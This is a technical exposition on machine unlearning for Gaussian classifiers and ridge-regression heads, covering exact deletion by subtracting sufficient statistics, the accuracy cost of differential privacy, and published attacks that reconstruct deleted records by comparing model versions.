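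One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix so that the result always has an inverse. *DISCERN* (2026), a study of removing whole classes from a network, compares its method with a variant that fits a Gaussian to every class using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Ledoit–Wolf estimates the mixing weight from the data, so the weight also depends on the deleted record. To update the weight exactly, the owner needs two more totals per class, Σ ‖xᵢ‖⁴ and Σ ‖xᵢ‖²xᵢ.

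### Shared covariance and classes with one record

Pooling the covariance is another remedy. Let N be the number of records in all classes and C the shared covariance, which is the sum of the class scatters divided by N. Removing x takes the same multiple of uuᵀ out of that sum. With t now measured by the shared covariance, Hjort's result becomes

t′ = t · ((N − 1)/N) · (n/(n − 1))² / (1 − n·t/((n − 1)N)).

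If the class of 12 shares its covariance with a class of 1,000, a record's t rises from 10 to 12.0 instead of 120. Most of the remaining change comes from the small class's mean, which pooling doesn't protect. For the outlier, sharing covariance with a second class of 1,000 limits t to 105.4, about half the increase under separate covariances.

The drawback is that one deletion now changes the scores of every class through more than the class frequencies. When the patient with the reading of 12 leaves, the hospital's shared variance falls from 2 to 0.57, and the distances of all healthy patients grow in the same proportion. The boundary between the groups moves from 7 to about 6.55.

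A class with a single record has no scatter, so it cannot have its own covariance, but a model with a shared covariance can include it, with the record as the class mean. Anyone who reads the model's parameters can then read that person's measurements. The removal formula would divide by zero, because the retrained model has no such class. Exact deletion must remove the class and its label, and recompute the other class frequencies and the shared covariance with N − 1 in place of N. If a class has two records, deleting one leaves the other person's record as the class mean.

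### Deletion by subtraction

The same formulas can be used to delete a record exactly. The owner computes the new mean and scatter from the old ones and x, updates the class frequencies, and inverts the new covariance. Training is deterministic, so the result is the same model that retraining without x would produce, and it satisfies both definitions of certified unlearning with ε = δ = 0. The owner adds no noise and makes no pass over the retained data. Subtracting x from the sufficient statistics gives the same result.

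March and Tombs (2020), in *Efficiently updating a covariance matrix and its LDL decomposition*, count the arithmetic. For a million records with 768 measurements each, their formula updates the covariance with about 1.2 million operations, while recomputing it takes about 590 billion. They also remove k records in one step. If the departing records have mean y and scatter S_y around that mean, then

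S′ = S − S_y − (nk/(n − k)) (y − m)(y − m)ᵀ.

A hospital can use this to delete a patient with dozens of readings at once.

The inverse formula also reduces computation, because updating the inverse of a 768 × 768 matrix takes on the order of 768² operations, while inverting the matrix from scratch takes on the order of 768³. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) uses a version of the formula that handles several records at once to speed up testing of linear discriminant analysis.

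### From summations to ridge heads

In machine unlearning, the idea comes from Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They write a learning algorithm as a function of a few sums, each of which adds up some quantity computed from one record at a time:

model = Learn(Σ g₁(xᵢ, yᵢ), …, Σ g_m(xᵢ, yᵢ)).

To forget a record, the owner subtracts its g-values from the sums and runs Learn again. The sums now equal those of the retained set, so the model is the same as one retrained on that set. The functions g must be fixed in advance for this to hold. If later sums depend on earlier results, as in gradient descent, Cao and Yang resume training from the old solution. This gives the retrained model only under extra conditions, such as a single possible end point.

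Cao and Yang's main example was Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript that uses naive Bayes, a classifier built from counts. Forgetting one sample took under a second, while retraining took more than a day. Zozzle also selects its features with a statistical test on the training data. Cao and Yang stored the counts behind that test and repeated the selection after each deletion, so the deleted sample no longer affected which features were chosen. Their worked formula for naive Bayes contains a slip that is also easy to make in a Gaussian classifier. It reduces the count of the deleted record's class but still divides by the old total N instead of N − 1.

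Researchers now apply the idea to the last layer of large networks. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, use a frozen pretrained network (the backbone or encoder) to turn each input into a vector f of 768 numbers. Only the head, a ridge regression on these vectors, learns from private data. It depends on two totals over all records, the sum of ffᵀ and the sum of f·yᵀ, where y encodes the label. If y is 1 for the record's class and 0 elsewhere, the first total is the sum of outer products pooled over classes, and the second contains the sum of vectors for each class. A Gaussian classifier with a shared covariance uses the same totals, plus the number of records in each class.

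Quan and colleagues also prove that vector sums alone are not enough. The records (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as (1, 1) and (0, 0) but different outer products, so they affect the head differently. A hospital that kept only its class means could not update its covariances.

In the federated setting, many organisations train one model without pooling their records. Each sends the totals of its additions and deletions to a server, which updates its own totals and solves for the new head. With 100 participants, the method reached 98.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86.4% on CIFAR-100, two standard image collections, the same as ridge regression trained in one place. For 200 single deletions in a row, it was orders of magnitude faster in total than methods that sometimes retrain. When each request removed 20% of the data, a step took about 45 seconds, of which computing the totals took about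 six and coordinating the participants took most of the rest.

### Deleting a label or deleting a record

A patient might withdraw only her diagnosis and let the hospital keep her measurement. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* distinguishes this label deletion from full-record deletion, where the resulting model must match one trained without her record.

Both requests require the same subtraction from the Gaussian classifier, because a reading without a diagnosis belongs to no class. A full-record deletion also requires the hospital to recompute anything it derived from readings alone, such as a common scale. A change of scale is linear, so the hospital can convert its totals to the new scale without the raw data, or avoid the conversion by keeping them in the original units.

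The quantized predictor, whose totals record the errors of a small base model, has no such shortcut when its codebook changes. In one test, deleting 100 of 162,770 face images and refitting the codebook moved every remaining image to different codebook entries. The full-record version therefore builds the codebook and base model from a random 0.5% of the data. Deleting a record from that 0.5% requires a full rebuild, while deleting any other record requires only subtraction. The label version can use all inputs for the codebook, because the codebook doesn't depend on labels. It was more accurate than the full-record version on all 15 tasks tested, by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

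The paper compares the label version with SISA, which splits the data into parts, trains a model on each, and retrains only the affected one after a deletion. On the 13 tasks with few classes, label deletion was 4 to 483 times faster on average, rebuilds included, and accuracy was at most 3.1 points lower. But on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy was 15.6 points lower. The paper also tested an exact ridge head, which keeps only a handful of plain totals, on two text tasks. The quantized version was more accurate by 0.4 points on news topics and by 1.6 on film reviews, a gap that was not statistically significant.

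### Gaussian updates inside a larger network

In *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use class-conditional Gaussians to guide deletion from a whole neural network. They compress the training images with a random projection and fit a Gaussian to each class. After each deletion request, they update the Gaussians and use the change to estimate what a retrained network would predict for the deleted images. The network then takes one noisy gradient step towards those predictions.

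This makes requests fast. On CIFAR-10, with 20 rounds of 400 deletions, a request took 2.55 seconds, compared with 12.90 for the next fastest method. Test accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 91.2% for retraining. But exact class statistics would not make the network's deletion exact, because they only supply a target for an approximate step. Shen and colleagues' published covariance update isn't exact either. For readings of 0, 2 and 4, deleting the 4 should leave a variance of 2 (dividing by one less than the count, as they do), but their formula gives 5.

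### What subtraction requires

The owner must have the record, or its contribution to the totals, when the request arrives. If the hospital erases the patient's row before updating the model, it no longer knows what to subtract. It could ask her for the reading again, but a mistake may go unnoticed. If she reports 11 instead of 12, the ill group ends up with a mean of 8.33 and a variance of 2.89, which are plausible but wrong. If she reports 13, the variance comes out negative, so the hospital can tell there is an error. For ridge heads, the participant must run the input through the backbone again or have stored the resulting vector, which is itself personal data that needs deleting.

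Rounding also adds error. Quan and colleagues found that head weights built from totals in single precision, with about seven significant digits, differed from the centrally trained ones by 0.01% to 0.6%. Double precision reduced the difference to about one part in a billion. The version that updates the inverse directly can accumulate error over many deletions, so they advise returning to a full solve when the updates become unreliable. Fauvel and colleagues avoid a similar update of the covariance's triangular factor because it is numerically unstable. The formulas are prone to rounding error when n − 1 − t, which they divide by, is close to zero, as it is for extreme outliers and for most records in small classes.

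Even the simple totals can fail in single precision. If readings are near 1,000 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average square is about 1,000,000.01. Single precision stores numbers of that size only in steps of 0.0625, so the variance of 0.01 is lost to rounding. Storing the totals as integers solves both problems. Readings between 0 and 20 with one decimal place become whole numbers up to 200, and the sum of squares for a million patients is at most 40 billion, which fits easily in a 64-bit integer. Subtracting records then leaves no rounding error, however many are deleted.

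The most serious limit concerns the encoder. Subtraction gives the same head as retraining on the remaining vectors, but Quan and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover an encoder trained on the deleted data. If the hospital uses a public encoder that never saw its patients, subtraction is enough. If it trained the encoder on its own patients' scans, the departed patient influenced the encoder and, through it, the vectors of everyone who remains. Subtracting her vector leaves that influence in place. For exact deletion, the hospital would have to retrain the encoder without her, run every retained scan through it again and rebuild the totals.

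## What each guarantee costs a Gaussian classifier in accuracy

Subtracting a deleted record gives the hospital exactly the classifier it would get by retraining without that record, so subtraction adds no error. A hospital that cannot subtract the record has to hide its influence with noise, which makes the classifier less accurate.

Suppose each patient now has 64 measurements and the ill class has 1,000 records. Within the class, the measurements are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the covariance is the identity matrix. The class mean lies 15 units from the origin. The hospital wants ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 and treats the class sizes as public. The standard formula then requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation 4.84 times the shift it has to hide.

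### Clipping the records

Without clipping, the global sensitivity of a class mean is infinite. Replacing a record x with x′ in a class of n records moves the mean by ‖x′ − x‖/n, and nothing limits how far x′ can be from x, so no finite amount of noise can hide every possible shift. A bigger class doesn't solve the problem, because even among a billion records, replacing one with another a trillion units away moves the mean by 1,000.

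Removing a real record typically moves the mean much less. Records in the example class lie about √64 = 8 units from the mean, so by the leave-one-out formula, removing a typical one moves the mean by 8/999, or about 0.008.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the mean. The hospital picks a radius r and multiplies any record x longer than r by r/‖x‖. Two clipped records lie at most 2r apart, so swapping or removing one moves the mean of n records by at most 2r/n. With r = 20 and 1,000 records, this bound is 0.04, five times the typical shift. *Differentially Private Prototypes for Imbalanced Transfer Learning* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) uses the same bound for private class means and also treats class sizes as known.

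The hospital has to choose the radius without looking at the data. Records in the example class are about 17 units long, so a radius of 20 would shorten roughly one in a thousand. A radius of 10 would shorten nearly all of them. The clipped mean would then be at most 10 units long. The true mean is 15 units long, so the error would be at least 5 however many patients there were. A radius of 200 would avoid this error but would require ten times as much noise as a radius of 20.

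### The error in a class of 1,000

Even without added noise, the mean of a sample of 1,000 patients differs from the true class centre, typically by √(d/n) = √0.064, or about 0.25.

Differential privacy adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.84 × 0.04 = 0.19 in each of the 64 coordinates. The length of the noise vector is √64 times that, about 1.55, which is six times the sampling error. For a per-instance certificate on a typical record, the noise has to hide a shift of only 0.008, so its length is about 0.31, and exact subtraction adds no noise.

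The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the sampling error only in proportion to 1/√n, so privacy reduces accuracy only slightly when the class is large enough. The private noise equals the sampling error when n = (2r × 4.84)², or about 37,600 records, and the per-instance noise equals it at about 1,500. Balle and Wang's exact calibration uses a multiple of 3.73 instead of 4.84, which cuts the private noise to 1.19 and the class size at which it equals the sampling error to about 22,300.

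To turn distances into accuracy, add a healthy class of the same size and shape whose mean lies D = 3 units away, and let the classifier know the covariance. It is right about a new ill patient when she lies closer to the estimated ill mean than to the estimated healthy one. If each coordinate of each estimated mean has an error of variance s², the difference between her two squared distances has mean D² and variance

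4D²(1 + s²) + 8ds² + 4ds⁴.

The probability of a correct answer is then about Φ(D²/√V), where V is this variance. It would be 93.3% if both means were known exactly. In the per-instance case, the table assumes one typical deletion from each class.

| Records per class | Sampling error | Private noise | Per-instance noise | Accuracy, subtraction | Accuracy, per-instance | Accuracy, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
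| 100 | 0.80 | 15.5 | 3.1 | 91.9% | 78.3% | 54.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.55 | 0.31 | 93.2% | 93.0% | 88.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.2% |

The per-instance column makes that method look slightly better than it is, because the column describes a typical record. A patient twice as far from the mean needs twice the noise, and that noise protects only her.

### What the retained data can save

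Retain sensitivity, which fixes the remaining records and varies only the deleted one, gives little relief for a clipped mean. If the retained mean is m_R, the worst permitted record lies at distance r from the origin on the opposite side, and adding it moves the mean by

(r + ‖m_R‖)/n.

The length of m_R is between 0 and r, so the shift is between r/n and 2r/n, which is at best half the global sensitivity. In the example the shift is 35/1,000, and the noise length falls from 1.55 to 1.36. It would fall to 0.78 if the retained mean were at the origin. A distant record has weight 1/n in the mean whatever the other records are, so having the others close together doesn't limit its effect as it would for a median.

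The inverse covariance, which the classifier needs for its scores, is different. Suppose the retained class has N records and covariance C, and the deleted record lay at u from the retained mean. With t = uᵀC⁻¹u, the inverse covariance that included her record was

((N + 1)/N) · [C⁻¹ − C⁻¹uuᵀC⁻¹/(N + 1 + t)].

The correction inside the bracket is at most 1/λ in any direction, where λ is the retained class's smallest variance in any direction. One record's effect is therefore limited if the class has some spread in every direction. Global sensitivity has no such limit because it also covers classes with no spread in some direction, for which 1/λ is infinite.

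An owner could make the global figure finite by adding 0.01 to every variance. The worst case is then a class whose retained records are all identical. One new record 40 units away lowers the inverse variance in its direction from 100 to about 0.6. In the example class, the worst permitted record lowers it from 0.99 to 0.45, a shift about 180 times smaller. With a million records, the ratio grows to about 11,000 because the worst-case class still has no spread.

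With 1,000 records, hiding even a smaller shift of 0.54 requires noise of about 2.6 on every entry of a matrix whose diagonal entries are 1, which makes the result useless. With a million records, the noise per entry is about 0.006.

Heinzler and colleagues prove a similar result for principal component analysis, which compresses records to the k directions in which they vary most. For records of length at most B, deleting m of them moves the chosen subspace by at most 4√2·mB²/((n + m)·gap), where gap is the difference between the kth and (k + 1)th largest variances in the retained data. A hospital that compresses its measurements this way before fitting the classifier could use the bound if a few directions account for most of the variance. In the example class all variances are equal, so the gap is zero and the bound does not limit how far the subspace can move.

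### Counts and covariances

Hiding the class size adds little error to the mean. The hospital can add noise separately to the class's clipped total and to its count, then divide the noisy total by the noisy count. Removing a patient changes the clipped total by at most 20 and the count by 1. If the hospital splits the privacy budget optimally between the two, the error in the mean is about 0.85, and the count accounts for less than a tenth of that.

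That is less than the 1.55 for a public class size, which covers replacing a patient, a swap that can change the total by 40. Deletion needs only the removal guarantee, so a hospital that adds noise to its totals breaks even at about 11,200 records instead of 37,600.

Covariances cost far more. Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Parametric Feature Transfer*, give a noise level for releasing a class mean and covariance together when every record has length at most 1. Each entry of both gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation

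(4/(nε)) · √(5 ln(4/δ)).

Scaling back to a radius of 20 multiplies this by 20 for the mean and by 400 for the covariance. For the example class, the noise in the mean has length 5.1, and each covariance entry gets noise of about 12.8, while the true entries are 1 or 0. Over 64 measurements, the covariance noise can add up to an error of about 200 in the estimated variance in some direction. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 2 million records.

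If the hospital already knew the class's approximate centre and clipped records to within 11 units of it, it would need only about 66,000 records for the same error. Pooling the covariance across classes also helps, since the noise then shrinks with the total number of records.

Noise can also leave a covariance matrix with negative variances. Beitollahi and colleagues replace it with the nearest matrix that has none, but some variances can then be exactly zero, so the matrix has no inverse. Their method doesn't need the inverse, because it draws synthetic records from the noisy Gaussians and trains a linear classifier on them. A Gaussian classifier uses the inverse, so it would also need a positive minimum for the variances.

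Earlier, Pathak and Raj (2010) avoided releasing covariances in *Large Margin Multiclass Gaussian Classification with Differential Privacy*. They trained the class centres and inverse covariances directly, so that each record lies closer to its own class than to any other by a margin, and added a random linear term to the training objective. The guarantee has δ = 0, and the noise grows with the square of the number of measurements. For 64 measurements at ε = 1, the random matrix has an average length of 8,450, compared with about 630 for Gaussian noise that hides the same change with δ = 0.00001.

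### Noise on every record

Some private classifiers add noise to each record before computing the totals, which produces much more error than adding it afterward. If the hospital added noise to every clipped record before averaging, the noise in each coordinate would need a standard deviation of 194. Averaging over 1,000 records would leave an error of length 49, which is √1,000 times the 1.55 from adding noise to the mean.

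*Towards Understanding the Impact of Model Size on Differential Private Classification* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies linear discriminant analysis under this kind of noise. Its upper bound on the error rate rises to 50%, equivalent to random guessing, as the number of measurements grows faster than the number of records. The error could therefore get that high, but the bound does not prove that it does.

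They also show that noise can change which measurements are worth keeping. In their example, one measurement has class means 5 apart and variance 1, and another has class means 10 apart and variance 10. With 200 clean records per class, the t-statistic (the gap between the means relative to its uncertainty) is 50 for the first and 32 for the second. Adding noise of variance 9 reverses the order, lowering the t-statistics to 16 and 23. They recommend ranking measurements by the gap alone and dropping those with the smallest gaps, which reduces both the clipping length and the accumulated noise. But their algorithm computes the ranking from the clean data, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the choice of measurements.

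Patients can add the noise themselves, before the hospital sees their data. *Locally Differentially Private Naive Bayes Classification* (Yilmaz, Al-Rubaie and Chang, 2019) describes a version in which each person adds Laplace noise to her own measurements. The hospital then fits a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, which ignores correlations between measurements, to the noisy data. With 64 measurements, each between −1 and 1, each measurement needs noise of scale 128 at ε = 1. After averaging over 1,000 people, the error in each class mean is still about 5.7, nearly three times the width of the range. Compressing to four measurements first would cut the error to about 0.36. Yilmaz and colleagues likewise found that using fewer dimensions improved accuracy.

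### What better private estimators achieve

The radius of 20 has to be large enough to allow for the hospital not knowing the class centre. Better estimators use a little of the privacy budget to find it. *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (Karwa and Vadhan, 2017) does this for a single Gaussian measurement. The method uses a noisy histogram to find the region where most readings lie, then clips to a narrow interval around it and releases a noisy mean. The noise is about σ√(log n)/(εn), up to constants, where σ is the standard deviation of the readings. This quickly falls below the sampling error σ/√n as n grows. If δ is above zero, the data owner needs no prior limit on where the mean lies.

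Kamath, Li and colleagues (2018) extended this to many measurements in *Privately Learning High-Dimensional Distributions*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they need about

d/α² + d/(αε)

records to estimate the mean of a class with known covariance to within α. The first term is the ordinary sampling requirement. For 64 measurements, α = 0.25 and ε = 1, the terms are 1,024 and 256, which suggests that privacy is almost free. The omitted constants matter, though. Clipping to 11 units around a known centre, with the standard noise formula, takes about 3,400 records to get the noise down to 0.25.

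Estimating the whole Gaussian, including its covariance, changes d to d² in both terms, and α becomes the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. With the same numbers, the terms are about 65,500 and 16,400. Kamath, Mouzakis and Singhal (2022) proved in *New Lower Bounds for Private Estimation and a Generalized Fingerprinting Lemma* that a private covariance estimate needs at least on the order of d² records to be accurate over all entries together, and d^(3/2) to be accurate in every direction.

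All these figures assume that the class is about equally wide in every direction. If one measurement has variance 100 and another 0.01, noise wide enough to hide a record in the first is far wider than the spread of the second. The owner could rescale the measurements using a private covariance, but estimating that takes more records than estimating the mean. *Covariance-Aware Private Mean Estimation Without Private Covariance Estimation* (Brown, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this step. It measures error in units of the class's spread, which is also how a Gaussian classifier measures distance. Its algorithms need about d/α² + d/(αε) records, but they take exponential time. In 2023 Brown, Hopkins and Smith, and separately Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, published versions that run in polynomial time.

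The fast methods guard against outliers, then add noise shaped like the class's covariance. In a class without outliers, every record moves the mean by roughly √d/n, so noise proportional to that shift has length about d/(εn), up to a constant. The per-instance noise of 0.31 has the same form. On well-behaved data, a good private estimator and a per-instance certificate therefore differ mainly by constant and logarithmic factors, and the gap of five in the worked example comes from the crude clipping.

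CoinPress, by Biswas, Dong and colleagues, repeatedly estimates the mean and clips around the latest estimate, while FriendlyCore filters the data first. But Wahdany and colleagues found that the plain clipped mean did better than the alternatives they tried when the owner already knew a good deal about the lengths of the records, as is common with features from a pretrained network.

### Rare classes

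Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for small classes. Suppose the ill class has only 300 records and the healthy class 10,000, with the means still 3 units apart. The noise added for privacy moves the estimated ill mean about 5.2 units from the true one, so most ill patients are closer to the healthy mean than to the estimated ill mean. The classifier labels about 8% of ill patients and 99.6% of healthy ones correctly. Without the noise, it would label about 93% of each group correctly.

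The hospital knows how much noise it added, so it can repair part of this. Subtracting the expected squared length of the noise, 26.7, from every squared distance to the ill mean brings accuracy to about 75% in both classes. The correction removes the bias against the rare class but can't restore the lost information.

*On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (2023) reports the accuracy on real images of private linear classifiers on top of a pretrained network. On CIFAR-100 with ε = 4, accuracy was 22.1% with 10 training images per class, 68.4% with 100 and 77.0% with 500. These are not Gaussian classifiers, but their accuracy depends on class size in the same way.

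Wahdany and colleagues fed images through a frozen public network, clipped the resulting vectors, released one noisy mean per class, and gave each new image the label of the nearest mean. This is a Gaussian classifier with equal class frequencies and a shared identity covariance. Each image belongs to only one class, so each class's mean can use the whole privacy budget. To test the method, they made CIFAR-100 unbalanced, with the largest class up to 100 times the size of the smallest. At that ratio, the smallest class has about five images.

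At low ε, the noisy means were less accurate than an ordinary linear classifier trained with private gradient descent. A method that adds no noise to any vector did better. It scores each image in a public collection by its total similarity to a class's private images, then randomly picks one with a high score to represent the class. This worked well on balanced data even at ε = 0.1, but the noisy means overtook it at higher ε. A private form of least squares beat both methods on balanced data but lost its lead as the imbalance grew. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the noisy means and the public-image method were both well ahead of the competing methods on the smallest quarter of the classes.

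The public images also limit accuracy. Without privacy, this method reached 74.0% on CIFAR-100, and more private data can't raise that figure much if no public image represents a class well.

### The accuracy that subtraction preserves

Exact subtraction keeps the noise-free classifier's accuracy. In *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family*, Turazza, Picone and Mamei (2026) built Gaussian classifiers from the same totals that subtraction uses, which are class counts, sums and sums of outer products. The features came from ResNet-18, an image network trained on ImageNet. The last row covers images with heavy noise, blur and other distortions.

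| Test images | Variances only, per class | Shared covariance | Separate covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 86.1% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5% | 63.9% | 66.5% |
| SVHN | 39.2% | 62.2% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100, distorted | 25.4% | 37.6% | 64.3% |

Giving each class its own covariance sometimes improves accuracy greatly, but separate covariances are also the hardest to release with differential privacy. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while even the careful private release needed tens of thousands of records for 64 measurements. An owner who wants privacy at ordinary values of ε would in practice have to share one covariance across classes or keep only the variances, which lowers accuracy by up to 39 percentage points in this table before adding any noise. Subtraction works with separate covariances, a shared covariance, or variances alone.

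Storage is the obstacle to subtraction. ResNet-50, a larger network, produces 2,048 features, so 100 separate covariance matrices hold about 420 million numbers. Turazza and colleagues reduce this by multiplying the features by a public random matrix before adding them up. The matrix doesn't depend on the data, so deletions never change it. Turazza and colleagues also note that an owner could add noise to the combined totals for differential privacy, and warn that totals from small classes can reveal individual records.

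### The price of stability alone

Requiring stability without privacy reduces accuracy much less. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (Chakraborty, Luo and Barber, 2026) derives how much accuracy the best possible estimator loses if it must be stable. Its worst-case stability is uniform stability applied to the estimate itself, where β is the largest shift that replacing one record can cause. Average-case stability also covers every dataset but averages the change over the dataset's records.

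For records within a ball of radius r, the ordinary mean already has worst-case stability 2r/n, so requiring that much costs nothing. Requiring more is ruinous. With a single measurement, the typical error of the best estimator, on the least favourable data, is

r − nβ/2

wherever this exceeds the ordinary sampling error. Halving β from 2r/n to r/n therefore allows an error of r/2, however many records there are. The best estimator achieves the extra stability by shrinking the mean towards zero, which makes it wrong whenever the true mean is far from zero. This also blocks a tempting shortcut to privacy, since the owner can't cut the noise substantially by choosing a more stable estimator than the clipped mean.

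Chakraborty and colleagues also give the error added by turning stability into privacy. Adding Laplace noise of scale β/ε to a β-stable estimate achieves δ = 0 and adds 2β²/ε² to the squared error. For a clipped mean of one measurement, that is 8r²/(n²ε²). If the hospital had 1,000 ill patients with one reading each between 0 and 20, the noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.028. With the ill group's variance of 3.5, the sampling error would be 0.059. The noise is therefore about half the sampling error for one measurement, compared with six times the sampling error for 64 measurements. The ratio is higher with more measurements because the records are longer, so the clipping radius has to grow, and the noise enters every coordinate.

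When records have no maximum length, average-case stability reduces accuracy less than worst-case stability does. Suppose the hospital knows only that the average squared length of a record is at most r². For worst-case stability, it has to discard every record longer than nβ/2, and it needs β of about r/√n to match the accuracy of the ordinary mean. Average-case stability allows the same accuracy with β = 24r/n. For a million records, these values of β are 0.001r and 0.000024r. The average-case method keeps even extreme records and scales down the whole mean only if the records' total length is unusually large, so one very long record can still move the mean a long way.

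## What an observer of the models can learn about deleted and remaining records

Exact subtraction gives the hospital the retrained classifier with no loss of accuracy, and it meets both definitions of certified unlearning with ε = δ = 0. But both definitions compare the model after deletion with a retrained model, so neither limits what someone can learn by comparing the new model with the one the hospital used before. Supporters of differential privacy think a deletion guarantee should protect the record against that comparison, while supporters of the retraining standard think it is enough to match the retrained model.

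### Recovering a record from two Gaussian classifiers

Suppose one record x leaves a class of n records. Let m be the class mean before the deletion and m′ the mean after it. The class total was n·m and is now (n − 1)·m′, so

x = n·m − (n − 1)·m′.

For the ill group, this is the earlier calculation 4 × 9 − 3 × 8 = 12. Besides the two models, the observer needs only n, and the classifier's frequencies reveal it. The healthy group lost nobody, so its count stays the same while the total number of records N falls by one. Its frequencies before and after, π and π′, therefore satisfy π/π′ = 1 − 1/N, and

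N = 1 / (1 − π/π′).

The healthy frequency goes from 4/8 to 4/7, so π/π′ is 7/8 and N is 8. Half of the eight patients were ill, so n is 4. An observer can also tell that the patient whose record was deleted was ill, because only the ill group's frequency fell.

Hiding the frequencies doesn't help. The removal formulas for the mean and the scatter imply that, if a measurement has variance v before the deletion and v′ after it,

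n·v − (n − 1)·v′ = n(n − 1)(m − m′)².

The observer knows everything in the equation except n. If the mean changed, the equation has exactly one positive solution. For the ill group, 3.5n − 0.67(n − 1) = n(n − 1) gives n = 4. If the mean did not change, the deleted record equals the mean.

Rounding partly protects large classes, because the recovery formula multiplies any rounding error by about n. If the hospital publishes means near 9 in single precision, the recovered reading is off by at most 0.001 in a group of 1,000, but by up to about 1 in a group of a million. In double precision, the error is negligible for both group sizes.

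Deleting patients in batches hides their individual readings only if each batch has at least three patients. If the patients with readings of 9 and 12 leave together, the group's total falls by 21 and its sum of squares by 225, and no other pair of readings fits both figures. If three patients leave, many sets of readings fit, though the observer still learns their average and spread.

Approximate deletion can leak almost as much as exact deletion. The active method that corrects the average from 9 to 8.1 needs noise with a standard deviation of only 0.62 at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. An observer who knows the old average can then estimate the deleted reading as 11.7, give or take 1.9. A passive method that returns 9 plus noise of a fixed width gives this observer no new information.

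### Two versions of a linear regression

A Gaussian classifier publishes averages, so it is an easy target. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, found that ordinary linear models are nearly as easy. Let w_D be the ridge regression weights on all the data and w_R the weights after retraining without a record that has measurements x and target b. With M = XᵀX + λI, where the rows of X are the original records, the earlier identity for leave-one-out ridge weights becomes

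M(w_D − w_R) = (b − xᵀw_R)·x.

The bracket is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record. Multiplying the change in the weights by M therefore gives a scalar multiple of the deleted record's vector of measurements.

The attacker doesn't know M, but can estimate it from a public sample of similar people. The model's intercept acts as a measurement equal to 1 for everyone, so the attacker can use it to find the unknown number in the bracket. If the product is (−0.5, −6), dividing by the first entry gives (1, 12), so the reading was 12. Only the direction of the product matters, so the public sample can be a different size from the private one. The attack fails if the retrained model predicts the deleted record perfectly, because deleting the record then doesn't change the weights.

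Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on 2018 income data from the American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas. They deleted each training record in turn and retrained from scratch, so the leak does not come from incomplete deletion. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, although the models explained only about 30% of the variation in income and so had memorised very little about individuals.

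They also ran a standard membership attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data, on a single linear model for the same tasks. They trained 64 "shadow" models on other people's data to learn what the output looks like with and without a given record. The attack did little better than guessing, so a model that reveals almost nothing by itself can still expose a record completely once a second version exists.

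The attack extends to models with a fixed encoder, where the attacker recovers the deleted record's encoded vector and then searches for an input that the encoder maps to that vector. For other loss functions, Bertran and colleagues approximate the change in weights by a Newton step, which yields the deleted record's gradient. In a classifier, this gradient also reveals the label, since only the correct class has a negative entry for its intercept. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the reconstructed images closely resembled the deleted ones, even for a CIFAR-10 model that labelled only half of new images correctly. The approximation makes these results less exact than those for linear regression. On support vector machines with randomly generated features, the attack did only about as well as picking the public record whose prediction changed most.

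### Probing a server that hides its totals

*Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026) shows that a participant in federated unlearning can find the totals (sufficient statistics) used to build a ridge head, even though many different totals give the same head. That ambiguity makes a ridge head seem safer than a Gaussian classifier. As in the ridge-head system described earlier, the server stores the total of outer products, S, and the vector totals for each label, G. It publishes the head W = A⁻¹G, where A = S + γI.

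The attacker submits an addition and a deletion together. The addition contains a made-up vector u and the deletion contains −u, both with the same label. Their outer products cancel, so S stays the same while G changes by a known amount Q. If the head was W₀ before and is W₁ after,

A(W₁ − W₀) = Q.

Each response gives one equation per label. With 512 features and ten labels, 52 well-chosen responses determine A, and then G = A·W₀. The attacker computes both totals before and after somebody else's deletion. Subtracting the later A and G from the earlier ones gives the deleted record's contributions, and γ cancels. For a single record, the difference in G has one non-zero column, whose position gives the label and whose entries are the encoded vector.

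Quan and Montana simulated 50 participants who classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 images encoded by ResNet-18. In double precision, all 2,220 attacks with made-up vectors succeeded. Because a server can easily detect such vectors by their size, Quan and Montana also tried an attack that submits only the attacker's own real images, with 104 responses before the deletion and 104 after. The table gives the error in the recovered part of G as a multiple of that part's true size.

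| Deleted data | Images | Error, double precision | Error, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | MNIST | 0.0000016 | 68 |
| One image | CIFAR-10 | 0.00000009 | 5.3 |
| One participant's images | MNIST | 0.00000001 | 0.39 |
| One participant's images | CIFAR-10 | 0.000000001 | 0.08 |
| A whole class | MNIST | 0.0000000003 | 0.013 |
| A whole class | CIFAR-10 | 0.00000000002 | 0.001 |

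In double precision the attacker recovered the label of every deleted image. In single precision the recovery rate fell to 10% on MNIST, which is no better than chance, and 37% on CIFAR-10. Rounding the head to single precision changed none of 10,000 test predictions, so it is a practical defence for single images. But it isn't reliable, because with made-up vectors the attacker still recovered 92 of 100 labels on MNIST and all 100 on CIFAR-10.

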